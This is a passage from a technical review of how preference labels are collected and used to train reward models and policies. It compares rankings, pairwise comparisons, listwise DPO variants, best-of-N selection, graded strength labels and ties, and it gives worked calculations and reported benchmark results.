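In this kind of search, the learner can show the same item repeatedly, which rarely happens in reward model training. The theorems also assume the Plackett–Luce model holds, which is a strong assumption when one person judges a list of outputs.

### One labeller, one taste

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) derive a gain from rankings in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, but they also cast doubt on that gain. Their algorithm estimates the reward of a new output by comparing it many times with a fixed reference output. Under the Plackett–Luce model, comparisons within a ranking are independent if they share no output. The algorithm can therefore get K/2 independent comparisons from a single ranking of K outputs, made up of K/2 copies of the new output and K/2 copies of the reference. The number of queries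 falls roughly in proportion to K, until one ranking contains all the repeated comparisons the algorithm needs.

No real labeller would behave like this. Someone who prefers A to B will put every copy of A above every copy of B, so the whole ranking gives no more information than one comparison. Wang and colleagues say that the benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model" and call for ranking models that better suit human feedback.

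The same thing can happen with outputs that share only some features, not just with exact copies. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumption behind the standard formula. Each labeller judges an output by its true reward plus a personal bias, and picks the output with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. This happens, for example, if each output has a separate bias drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side.

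Applying the same account to a ranking means assuming that a labeller's bias for one output is unrelated to their bias for the next. A labeller who dislikes long answers violates this assumption, because the dislike affects every long answer in the ranking. If four outputs differ only in length, some labellers may order them from short to long and the others from long to short. The order of the first pair then determines the order of the rest, so the ranking is worth one comparison instead of 3.8.

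Labellers disagree partly because of carelessness and hesitation, which vary from one judgement to the next, and partly because of lasting differences in taste. Rankings average out the carelessness and hesitation about as well as the formula implies, but a person's lasting tastes average out only across many people, not within that person's list. If the aim is to learn what labellers prefer on average, 2(K − H) is therefore likely to be too high whenever these tastes cause much of the disagreement. Four comparisons by four people may then provide more information than one person's ranking of four items, even though the two are nearly equal under the formula. The problem is worse with longer lists, because more of the dataset depends on each labeller's taste.

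### More outputs per prompt or more prompts

A reward model also has to work on prompts that no labeller has seen, which is a reason to spend labels on many prompts. Suppose labellers have time to read 36,000 outputs:

| How labellers spend the reading | Prompts covered | Pair equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Binary comparisons | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Rankings of 4 | 9,000 | 34,500 |
| Rankings of 9 | 4,000 | 49,400 |

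Ranking four outputs instead of comparing two nearly doubles the information but halves the number of prompts covered. Ranking nine instead of four adds another 43% to the information but cuts the number of prompts by more than half again. Longer lists reduce the time spent reading prompts but increase the time spent sorting outputs.

The linear model gives a rough idea of how much is lost by using fewer prompts. The pair equivalents also hold in this model on average, if the features of outputs vary about as much on one prompt as on another. But a ranking of K outputs gives information about at most K − 1 directions in feature space. If a thousand people rank the same four poems, their rankings give very precise information about three directions and none about the rest, including those that matter for computer code. Spreading the same amount of information over more prompts covers more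 directions.

A policy can perform badly when the data covers some outputs poorly, even if the reward estimates fit the data as well as possible. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible outputs in which a policy that always picks the output with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best output by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. They propose lowering the estimated rewards of poorly covered outputs, which makes the shortfall shrink as labels accumulate. They see the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting model as a practical way to do this. Since binary comparisons are rankings with K = 2, the failure is possible with rankings too. For choosing new labels, they suggest comparing outputs whose difference in features is poorly covered by existing comparisons. Under that rule, a new kind of prompt would be a better choice than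 a fifth output that resembles the first four.

In more than 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues tested which comparisons train a good reward model. They used three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, a fine-tuned version of each, and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the labellers. A simulated labeller was more likely to choose correctly when the two outputs' scores were further apart, and the experimenters varied the labeller's reliability so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. They used between 5,000 and 40,000 labels. The reward models under test were small and took fixed numerical summaries of the text as input. Each then picked the best of 500 outputs for new prompts, and the simulated labeller's own scoring model graded its picks.

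Sun and colleagues tested whether a simulated labeller should compare two outputs to the same prompt, as is usual, or outputs to two different prompts chosen at random. With 40,000 labels in each case, comparisons across prompts gave better reward models. To find out why, they generated ten outputs per prompt, scored them, and built two artificial datasets. When each pair consisted of the two middle-ranked outputs, comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped greatly. When each pair consisted of the best and worst outputs, comparing across prompts brought little benefit and no evident harm. Ordinary random pairs had score gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so two samples from the same model are often too similar in quality for a comparison between them to be very informative.

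The main cause is probably label noise. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the rewards of outputs to one prompt follow a normal distribution, a simulated labeller of a certain reliability is correct about 67% of the time. If the spread of rewards roughly triples, the same labeller is correct about 84% of the time. Comparing across prompts widens the typical gap in reward between outputs, because some prompts lead to higher-scoring outputs than others.

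Comparing outputs across prompts helps a simulated labeller more than it would help a person, because the scoring model puts every output on one scale. Human labellers may have no common scale for answers to different questions, and their choices could reflect how much they like the prompt. The result therefore supports showing labellers outputs that differ in quality more strongly than it supports asking them to compare across prompts.

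It also seems to contradict the calculation of pair equivalents, where equal outputs made the largest contribution to Fisher information. The contradiction disappears once the reward depends on features. Suppose it rises with a single feature, with a true weight of 1, and the reward model has to learn that weight. A comparison between outputs that differ by x in the feature carries information of x² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the better output wins. The labeller's uncertainty is greatest when x is small, but then there is hardly any difference to learn from:

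- At x = 0.5, the better output wins 62% of the time and the information is 0.06.
- At x = 2.4, it wins 92% of the time and the information peaks at 0.44.
- At x = 6, it wins 99.8% of the time and the information is back down to 0.09.

The best comparisons are therefore fairly easy, but not so easy that the result is certain. According to Sun and colleagues' theory, very wide gaps are also a problem, because estimates of the reward become unstable when the preferred output almost always wins. In their experiments with simulated labellers, random pairs of outputs from one prompt were too close. Ranking several outputs partly addresses this. If rewards are normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst of four outputs is on average 1.8 times the gap between two, so a longer list is more likely to contain at least one informative pair. Keeping all the pairs retains that one while avoiding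 the bias that comes from keeping only the extremes.

The same runs tested whether the Bradley–Terry loss is needed. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to choose between outputs needs only the right order, not the right probabilities. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier trained to predict, from one output alone, whether it won its comparison. The classifier did better overall and lost less accuracy as labels got noisier, but the Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that. If two labellers agree 73% of the time and each has the same chance of error on every comparison, each is wrong about 16% of the time. However, a policy trained by reinforcement learning also responds to the size of reward differences, which picking the best of 500 outputs does not test.

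Another way to improve comparisons within a prompt is to let the outputs share text. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a tree of outputs for each prompt, so that several outputs begin with the same passage and then branch, sometimes more than once. The baseline used outputs written independently. Both datasets had about 20,000 pairs, labelled by GPT-4, for each of three tasks (conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics). The experimenters trained a reward model on each dataset and then a 7-billion-parameter policy on each reward model. With GPT-4 as judge, policies from the tree data won 74% of contests against the baseline policies in conversation, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summaries, for an average of 65%.

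This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding, because their unhelpful pairs had similar rewards, whereas branches of a tree have similar text. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can share three correct steps and then diverge, one reaching the right answer and the other a wrong one. The gap in reward is wide, and the steps they don't share almost certainly caused it. Qiu and colleagues explain the gain differently. In their theory, a reward model infers the relative quality of two outputs by following links of similarity and comparison between them. The theory predicts that trees do better when the task is very varied and labels are scarce, do worse on equally varied tasks if inference between similar outputs is almost free of error, and make no difference in other cases. The experiments did not cover the conditions under which the theory predicts that trees do worse.

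Trees may also reduce how much labellers have to read. If labellers skip the shared opening, they have 21% less text to judge on average than with independent outputs, though there was no saving on the summaries. No human labellers took part, so whether people can ignore the opening is untested.

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues varied the number of outputs per prompt while holding the total number of labels fixed. Sun and colleagues always labelled pairs, and Qiu and colleagues changed how the outputs related to each other. Their results show that the choice of outputs can matter a great deal at a fixed number of labels, but not how long a ranking can get before its extra information no longer makes up for labelling fewer prompts.

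## Training the policy directly on more than two outputs

A developer with rankings can skip the reward model and train the policy on them directly. DPO does this for pairs, and several newer methods extend it to longer lists. Their published scores are usually higher than DPO's. But most of the experiments compare training on a whole list with training on a single pair from it, and some of the largest gains come from changes that would help with pairs too.

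### The DPO loss for a ranking of three

In DPO, the reward of an output is β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Call β log(π/π₀) the output's score, s. The prompt term cancels from the Plackett–Luce formula just as it does for a pair, so the loss for three outputs ranked A, B, C is

loss = −log [ exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)) ] − log [ exp(s_B) / (exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)) ].

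The first part covers the choice of A from all three outputs. The second covers the choice of B over C and is identical to the DPO loss for that pair. If labellers name only the best output, only the first part remains. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) gives the general form for a labeller who ranks the top k outputs of a longer list. That form includes only the first k choices.

Before training, every score is 0 and the loss is log 3 + log 2, or 1.79. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of A, halving that of C and leaving that of B unchanged lowers the loss to 1.69.

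### Other losses for the same list

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier list methods. PRO (preference ranking optimization) treats a ranking as a series of choices and applies the Plackett–Luce loss to the whole list. LiPO (listwise preference optimization) works with weighted pairs. Its best-known version borrows a method from search engine research and weights each pair by how much swapping its two items would change a measure of ranking quality. Such measures give the most weight to the top of the list. In a common one, position p has weight 1/log₂(p + 1), so if neighbouring outputs differ equally in quality, swapping the first and second lowers the score by 0.37, while swapping the third and fourth lowers it by 0.07. Unequal weights can break the rule that keeps split rankings free of bias, so LiPO may estimate reward gaps less accurately in exchange for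 a better order at the top.

In *MPPO*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) drop the starting model π₀ and score an output by the average probability of its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts in which GPT-4 scored four outputs to each prompt. A loss that compared the best output with the other three did better than a Plackett–Luce loss on all four. The model trained with it won 21.6% of contests against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, compared with 15.9% for DPO and 23.4% for SimPO, a pairwise method that also needs no starting model.

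This is weak evidence against rankings, because the choice of score puts the Plackett–Luce loss at a disadvantage. The score is an average probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. Even if the best output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the Plackett–Luce formula gives the best output only a 48% chance of being the first choice. The winning loss adds up the three score differences before converting them to a probability, which allows a probability of up to 95%.

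λ-DPO replaces the ranking with a target distribution. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, start from datasets that rate several qualities of each output. Each quality gives every output a share of the preference, and a set of weights, λ, mixes these shares into one target, such as 50% for A, 40% for B and 10% for C. The policy's own share for an output is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the list. The loss compares the two:

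loss = −Σ (target share) × log(policy share).

The push on each score is the target share minus the policy share, so the pushes stop when the two distributions match.

Tang and Feng's framework, ranked choice modelling, can use any suitable model of how labellers choose. They test the Plackett–Luce model and Mallows-RMJ, which uses only the order of the outputs. Mallows-RMJ assumes that the outputs have a true ranking and that the labeller picks an output with probability proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of better outputs on the list and φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5, the labeller picks the best of three outputs 57% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%, however close they are in quality. Tang and Feng estimate φ for each prompt from how uncertain the language model's next-token predictions are.

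The exact Mallows loss counts misordered outputs, so it has no useful gradient, and training uses a smoothed version instead. For one pair, the smoothed loss is proportional to σ(s_loser − s_winner), which is bounded above, unlike the DPO loss. If the policy scores the loser 4 points above the winner, the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.98 for the DPO loss and 0.02 for the smoothed loss, before the latter is multiplied by a factor that depends on φ. Labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore have little effect, which helps if those labels are mistakes.

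Liu and colleagues' GraphDPO sorts outputs into groups of equal quality. It draws an arrow from each output to every output in a lower group, and none within a group. Each output's loss is the negative log-probability of choosing it from a set that contains it and all outputs in lower groups. GraphDPO averages these losses over all outputs that rank above at least one other. When the ranking has no ties, this average equals the Plackett–Luce loss divided by a constant, and for two outputs of different quality it equals the DPO loss.

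### What happens to good outputs that are not the best

Several of these losses make a good output less likely because another output was better. Suppose A and B are both good, C is bad, and the policy scores all three equally. The table shows how each loss initially changes the scores. Only the pattern within a row matters, because developers can adjust the step size.

| Label and loss | A | B | C |
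|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst only, DPO | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Top choice, Plackett–Luce | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Complete ranking, Plackett–Luce | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| Complete ranking, Mallows with φ = 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Target of 50%, 40% and 10%, λ-DPO | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.23 |
| A and B tied above C, GraphDPO | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 |

When a label gives only the top choice, A, the Plackett–Luce loss at first lowers B as much as C. Tang and Feng show that the push on an unchosen output grows with its current weight, so the loss can lower B more than C as training goes on. Once the weights of A, B and C reach 4, 2 and 1, another label that chooses A pushes B down by 0.29 and C by 0.14. If many people labelled the same prompt, some would choose B, which would offset this push. With one label per prompt, the policy has to learn from other prompts that outputs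 like B are good.

The Mallows loss starts the same way even when it has the complete ranking. While all scores are equal, it raises the winner's score and lowers all the others equally, so specifying which output is second-best has no effect. With three outputs, the loss begins to raise the second-best output, B, only when the score of the winner, A, is about 1.8 above the other two.

Ties cause a different problem for losses that require a strict order. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and seven are correct. A strict ranking must order the correct solutions arbitrarily, and the Plackett–Luce loss then pushes down the probability of two of them. If only three are correct, the loss pushes up the probability of two wrong solutions. These errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but they add noise to training. GraphDPO avoids them by pushing up all the correct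 solutions equally.

Rankings from a fixed reward model or an automatic checker can also push a policy too far. Such a labeller always ranks a given pair the same way, so a pairwise or Plackett–Luce loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their loss would reach zero only if the gaps grew without limit. A KL penalty restrains the gaps during their training, but it falls to zero by the end. λ-DPO has a finite target as long as every output has a nonzero probability in it.

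All the losses in the table depend only on differences between scores, so they can improve while A becomes less likely, as long as the others fall faster. The lost probability then goes to outputs that no labeller has judged. Xie and colleagues mention a variant of DPO designed to stop preferred outputs from losing probability.

### How much of the gain comes from the list

The three most recent methods all report better results than DPO.

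| Method and policy | Source of the order | Test | DPO | List method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-DPO, Llama 3 8B | Ratings of separate qualities | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| Mallows on the top two of five, Llama 3 8B | A reward model | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 40.2% | 53.0% |
| | | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 41.2% | 42.0% |
| | | Arena-Hard, win rate | 32.6% | 37.2% |
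| GraphDPO on eight outputs, Qwen3 4B | Automatic checkers | GSM8K, school mathematics | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| | | MATH-500, competition mathematics | 82.7% | 87.4% |
| | | APPS, programming | 68.4% | 72.9% |

The λ-DPO result is the weakest evidence on whether training on lists helps. On three other base models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the average gain over DPO was between 1.0 and 3.1 points, and the table of results has no error bars. Nearly four fifths of the gain on Llama 3 8B came from two benchmarks, a set of science questions and a set of 273 pronoun puzzles. All six benchmarks have fixed answers, so they don't test whether people prefer the policy's outputs. Besides using more outputs than DPO, λ-DPO uses graded shares instead of a single winner, and several ratings of every output instead of one comparison. Any of these differences could have caused the gain.

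Tang and Feng's experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of training on the full list. The base model generated five outputs for each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model ranked them. Every method used these rankings and so needed about the same amount of labelling, but the DPO baseline used only one comparison from each, between the best and worst outputs.

AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare a policy's outputs with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A policy trained with the Mallows loss on the same single pair as DPO won 48.7% of these comparisons, so about two thirds of the method's advantage over DPO did not depend on a list. With labels for the top two of five outputs, the win rate rose to 53.0%. Labels for the top three gave 52.6%, and complete rankings gave 51.1%. With standard errors of 1.7 points, these three list results are too close to rank. Tang and Feng suggest that the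 order of the weaker outputs is harder to judge and adds noise.

Response length explains much of the remaining improvement. With the Plackett–Luce loss, replacing the single pair with the top choice of five raised the win rate from 40.2% to 48.1%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 41.2% to 41.3%. SimPO, which trains on pairs, had the highest adjusted rate for this policy, at 44.2%. The adjusted results also varied by base model. The Mallows loss on the top two scored 6.3 points higher than DPO on Mistral 7B but 2.4 points lower on Gemma 2 9B.

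The results also depend on the judge. With GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-4.1-mini as the Arena-Hard judge, the Mallows loss won 27.4% of contests after training on one pair and 25.8% after training on the top two, while DPO won 25.9%. The confidence intervals overlap and cover only the variation between test prompts, not between repeated training runs, so the results don't establish that the longer label helped.

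Tang and Feng also split each ranking of the top two of five outputs into the seven overlapping pairs it implies and trained DPO on those. The win rate fell to 38.5%, the adjusted rate fell to 33.0%, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. This seems to contradict the calculation that splitting loses little information, but if Tang and Feng shuffled the pairs, the poor result may come from the same overfitting that InstructGPT's developers saw rather than from any flaw in splitting.

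Liu and colleagues trained with several random seeds, and GraphDPO's gain over DPO was well above the variation between seeds on all three tests. Its lead over the strongest list baseline is less certain. On MATH-500, GraphDPO beat LiPO by 2.0 points, or ten of the 500 problems. The table omits a version of GraphDPO that also trains on known correct solutions, which the DPO baseline did not have.

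Every preference method in these experiments generated eight outputs per problem, and the checker scored all of them. DPO then trained on only the best and worst, so it discarded most of the labels, as the baseline did in Tang and Feng's work. The gain is not simply a benefit of longer lists, because GSM8K's checker only marks answers right or wrong, which leaves at most two groups to compare.

Single-seed runs on GSM8K with fewer outputs suggest that ignoring ties accounts for part of the gain. With two outputs per problem, GraphDPO reached 88.8% and PRO reached 86.7%. The two losses are identical for a pair of unequal outputs, so the difference probably comes from ties, where both outputs are right or both are wrong. PRO picks an arbitrary winner for each tie, while GraphDPO skips it. The untrained policy solves 81% of the problems, which implies that at least 69% of its pairs are tied.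 A developer using ordinary DPO could get the same benefit by discarding ties.

GraphDPO's accuracy then rose with more outputs, to 92.0% with four and 92.4% with eight. But four outputs need twice as many checks as two, and a larger set is also more likely to contain both a right and a wrong solution. The runs don't show whether using the extra checks on more pairs would have worked as well.

APPS is a better test of longer rankings because its checker reports the fraction of tests that each program passes. Liu and colleagues report that GraphDPO improved on the untrained policy by 16.8 points for problems with two levels of quality among the eight outputs, 25.9 points for three levels and 36.2 points for four or more. They attribute the larger gains to the extra levels, but problems on which the untrained policy has mixed success may be the easiest to improve on, and the comparison includes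 no other training method. Liu and colleagues also give inconsistent counts. They place all 400 problems in these groups, 329 with two levels and 71 with more, but say that only 47% of the problems had two or more levels.

### How many outputs to choose from

The DPO baselines of Tang and Feng and of Liu and colleagues used the best and worst of five or eight outputs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses how the number of candidates, N, affects pairs chosen in this way. It studies reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and assumes a labeller who always identifies the better output.

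The mathematics is simplest when each pair consists of the best of N outputs and a fresh output from the same policy. The reward model then learns how much more common an output is among winners than among ordinary outputs. If no single output is very likely, an output that beats a fraction F of the others gets a reward of

r = (N − 1) × log F + constant.

If one output beats 90% of the others and another beats 50%, their rewards differ by 0.59 when N is 2 and by 4.1 when N is 8. A wider gap makes the order easier to learn because the reward model can make a larger error without reversing it.

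The disadvantage of a large N is that fewer pairs compare middling outputs with each other. If the dataset keeps the best and worst of N outputs, both come from the middle half of the quality range only when all N do, which happens for 1 pair in 4 when N is 2 but 1 in 256 when N is 8. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the reward gaps grow in proportion to N, and derive bounds showing that coverage can shrink exponentially with N. A loss that uses the complete ranking avoids this problem because it also compares the middling outputs.

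They conclude that larger sets are better when labels are scarce, and smaller sets when labels are plentiful and generating outputs is the main constraint. On synthetic data, large sets gave more accurate reward models when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points.

The test on real prompts supported only part of this. Pukdee and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts, outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and an existing reward model as the labeller. Larger sets again helped when pairs were scarce, and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. But as the number of pairs grew, small sets caught up with large ones without overtaking them. One explanation they offer is that the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible outputs, so poor coverage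 mattered less.

Developers can also change which outputs enter the set. The reward gap between two outputs grows when more of the policy's outputs fall between them in quality, so it helps to generate outputs between those the reward model most needs to tell apart, such as harmful and acceptable outputs in the case of safety. With N = 4, including more low-scoring outputs improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it.

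The advice to use large sets when labels are scarce is based on counting each pair as one label, however many outputs the labeller had to consider. For human labellers, this leaves out most of the work. In the UltraFeedback test, a person would have to read about 33,000 outputs to produce the 2,048 pairs with N = 16, but only about 16,000 to produce the 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A knockout tournament to find the best of 16 outputs takes fifteen comparisons, each of which could have been a training pair. Pukdee and colleagues put the number of comparisons at log₂ N, which would be four, but that is the number of rounds. Large sets therefore save human effort mainly when the best candidate is obvious at a glance. That may be true of images, which Pukdee and colleagues give as an example, but it is rarely true of long texts.

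## Recording how much better an output is, and in which respects

Unlike a longer ranking, a strength label gives labellers nothing more to read, since it only adds a grade such as "slightly better" to an ordinary comparison. Attribute ratings require more judgement because labellers must give every output several scores. The extra detail helps only if the loss function can use it and labellers mean roughly the same thing by the same grade.

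### Three ways to put a grade into the loss

Write d for the winner's reward minus the loser's. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(d), and a grade can change it in three ways:

- A margin m goes inside the logistic function, giving −log σ(d − m). The winner then has to be well ahead before the loss gets small. Lambert notes that developers who have separate quality scores can use their difference, so scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.
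- A weight w multiplies the loss, giving −w log σ(d). This has the same effect as putting the pair into the dataset w times.
- A soft target z replaces the claim that the winner is better with a probability that it is.

With a soft target, the loss is

loss = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d).

Suppose "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the winner. The slope of the loss is then σ(d) − 0.75, which is zero at d = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The loss there is 0.56, compared with 0.69 at d = 0 and 0.80 at d = 3, so the loss rises if the reward model is either underconfident or overconfident. A tie has a target of 50% and pulls d towards 0.

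A single hard label has no such minimum, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows. Margins and weights don't change this. The table gives the push on the winner's reward for "slightly better" and "much better" labels, using margins and weights of 1 and 3, and soft targets of 75% and 100%, respectively.

| Loss | Slightly better, d = −1 | d = 1 | d = 3 | Much better, d = −1 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
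|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grade | +0.73 | +0.27 | +0.05 | +0.73 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Margin | +0.88 | +0.50 | +0.12 | +0.98 | +0.88 | +0.50 |
| Weight | +0.73 | +0.27 | +0.05 | +2.19 | +0.81 | +0.14 |
| Soft target | +0.48 | +0.02 | −0.20 | +0.73 | +0.27 | +0.05 |

Only the soft target ever pushes the winner's reward back down.

### Llama 2's margin

The best-known use of a margin is in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models. Meta's labellers wrote a prompt, chose between two outputs, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta preferred pairs to other formats mainly because they let it cover more varied prompts, and it gathered over a million of them. It then trained its helpfulness reward model without a margin and with two sets of margins, and measured accuracy separately for each grade:

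| Margins, from strongest grade to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain was half a point overall and at most 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. The margin also pushed reward scores towards the extremes and split them into a high group and a low group, more so when the margin was larger. Meta was concerned about this because PPO can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

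A small calculation shows how the split can arise. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, 75% prefer C to D, and every labeller calls the difference significant in both comparisons. Without a margin, the best-fitting reward differences are 0.41 for A over B and 1.10 for C over D. With a margin of 3, they are 2.32 and 3.70. The margin therefore raises the first difference from a little over a third of the second to almost two thirds.

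Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to diminishing improvements once the dataset had grown. Labellers still recorded four grades, but according to Liu, Pan and colleagues in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), training treated the top two grades as the same and discarded pairs given the other two. This method discards more labels as a policy improves. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better" labels rose sharply because labellers were increasingly choosing between two good outputs.

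### What finer grades are worth if labellers are unbiased

Reward models trained on binary labels don't seem good at inferring which pairs are close. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar reward differences for pairs where labellers diverged and pairs where they agreed. This was true even of models trained on every labeller's verdict instead of the majority's. Grades could therefore supply information about closeness that binary labels fail to convey in practice.

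Liu and colleagues work out when soft targets are justified. They give each grade a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. Their one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd, is that for any pair of outputs, the average of these numbers over labellers equals the share of the population that prefers the first output. For binary labels, reward modelling already makes this assumption.

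If it holds, every scale gives the same loss on average, so with unlimited labels they would all lead to the same rewards. The benefit of finer grades is less noise in a limited dataset. Take a pair on which 65% of people prefer A:

| Options | One unbiased way to answer | Variance of a label | Binary comparisons it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 65% of the time, B 35% | 0.228 | 1 |
| A, tie or B | A 30% of the time, a tie 70% | 0.053 | 4.3 |
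| The same, plus a grade worth 0.8 | That grade half the time, a tie half the time | 0.023 | 10 |

The last column follows because the variance of the fitted reward difference is proportional to a label's variance divided by the number of labels.

The general proof relies on the fact that anyone can turn a fine label into a coarse one by tossing a weighted coin, for example by recording each 0.8 as "A is better" with a probability of 80%. The toss adds noise and no information, so the coarse label can't be better than the fine one. Liu and colleagues show formally that finer grades never raise the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, and that this also applies to DPO.

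A labeller can be unbiased and still ignore the middle of the scale, so "never raise" is weaker than the table suggests. If labellers give only the top and bottom grades, a five-point scale works as a binary one. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains models to ask research questions, began with ratings from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. After a quarter of the labelling, over 85% of the ratings were a 1 or a 5.

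To test the theory, Liu and colleagues simulated the labels. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to give each of about 77,000 pairs from a public preference dataset a true probability. From these probabilities, they drew binary labels, three-level labels with ties, and five-level labels worth 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They trained two small reward models five times on each kind of label, and also trained them on the exact probabilities. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, drawn from different sources than the training pairs.

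| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties produced most of the improvement, and adding two more grades gained 0.8 points for one model and nothing for the other. Allowing ties also produced the largest drop in the variances above. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the formats differed by at most about half a point.

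These figures are probably near the upper limit of what grades can do. The simulated labellers were unbiased by construction, so the theory's one assumption held automatically. Their binary labels were also noisy, which gave a soft target more room to improve on them. Liu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities so that the most common values lay between 60% and 70%, to match the many weak preferences in two existing datasets. At 65%, two labellers would agree only 55% of the time, whereas OpenAI's labellers agreed on nearly three pairs in four.

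### What a tie can teach

Developers often throw ties away because the ordinary loss needs a winner. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the dataset at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2, 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2, 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

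Liu and colleagues conclude that some ties help. The RewardBench figures support this weakly, since the best share of ties was 75% for one model and 25% for the other, and several mixtures did worse than no ties. More strikingly, the reward models were about as accurate with 75% ties as with none, even though only a quarter as many pairs, 8,192, had a winner. Either ties carry nearly as much information as decisive labels, or 8,192 decisive labels were already enough. Training on those 8,192 pairs alone would have shown which explanation is right.

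Ties had a clearer effect on the size of the rewards. Gemma's loss on held-out pairs, measured against the true probabilities, was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties, though its accuracy changed by only about a point. Hard labels had pushed the rewards much too far apart. *TODO* (2024), which extends DPO to ties, similarly reports that the gap between preferred and rejected outputs grew more slowly for policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters when the training data contained more ties.

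The Rao–Kupper model of 1967, an older approach, gives ties their own probability. A beats B with probability w_A/(w_A + λw_B), where w is again the exponential of the reward and the threshold λ is at least 1. The probability of a tie is whatever remains after both outputs' chances of winning are subtracted. With λ = 2 and two equal outputs, each wins a third of the time and a third of the comparisons are ties. Liu and colleagues consider this needlessly complicated, because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties and a five-level scale would need three thresholds. They don't mention that a developer can fit the thresholds to the labels, and so learn how large a difference labellers have in mind when they choose a grade, instead of deciding beforehand that "slightly better" means 75%.

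### When labellers use the same grade differently

Differences in how people use a scale don't average out as well as individual errors that go in both directions. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B. Half the labellers are bold and record every preference as "better", worth 1 or 0. The other half are cautious and record every preference as "slightly better", worth 0.75 or 0.25. The bold labellers average 0.75, which matches the theory. The cautious ones average 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, because both of their labels are closer to 0.5. Together they average 0.69, so the fitted reward difference is 0.79 instead of 1.10.

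More labels won't correct the difference between bold and cautious labellers, which does the most harm when the two groups judge different material. If bold labellers judge the poems and cautious ones judge the code, an equally clear preference counts for 1.10 in poems and 0.51 in code, and training puts about twice as much pressure on the policy to improve its poems. Binary labels avoid this problem because they give every preference the same weight.

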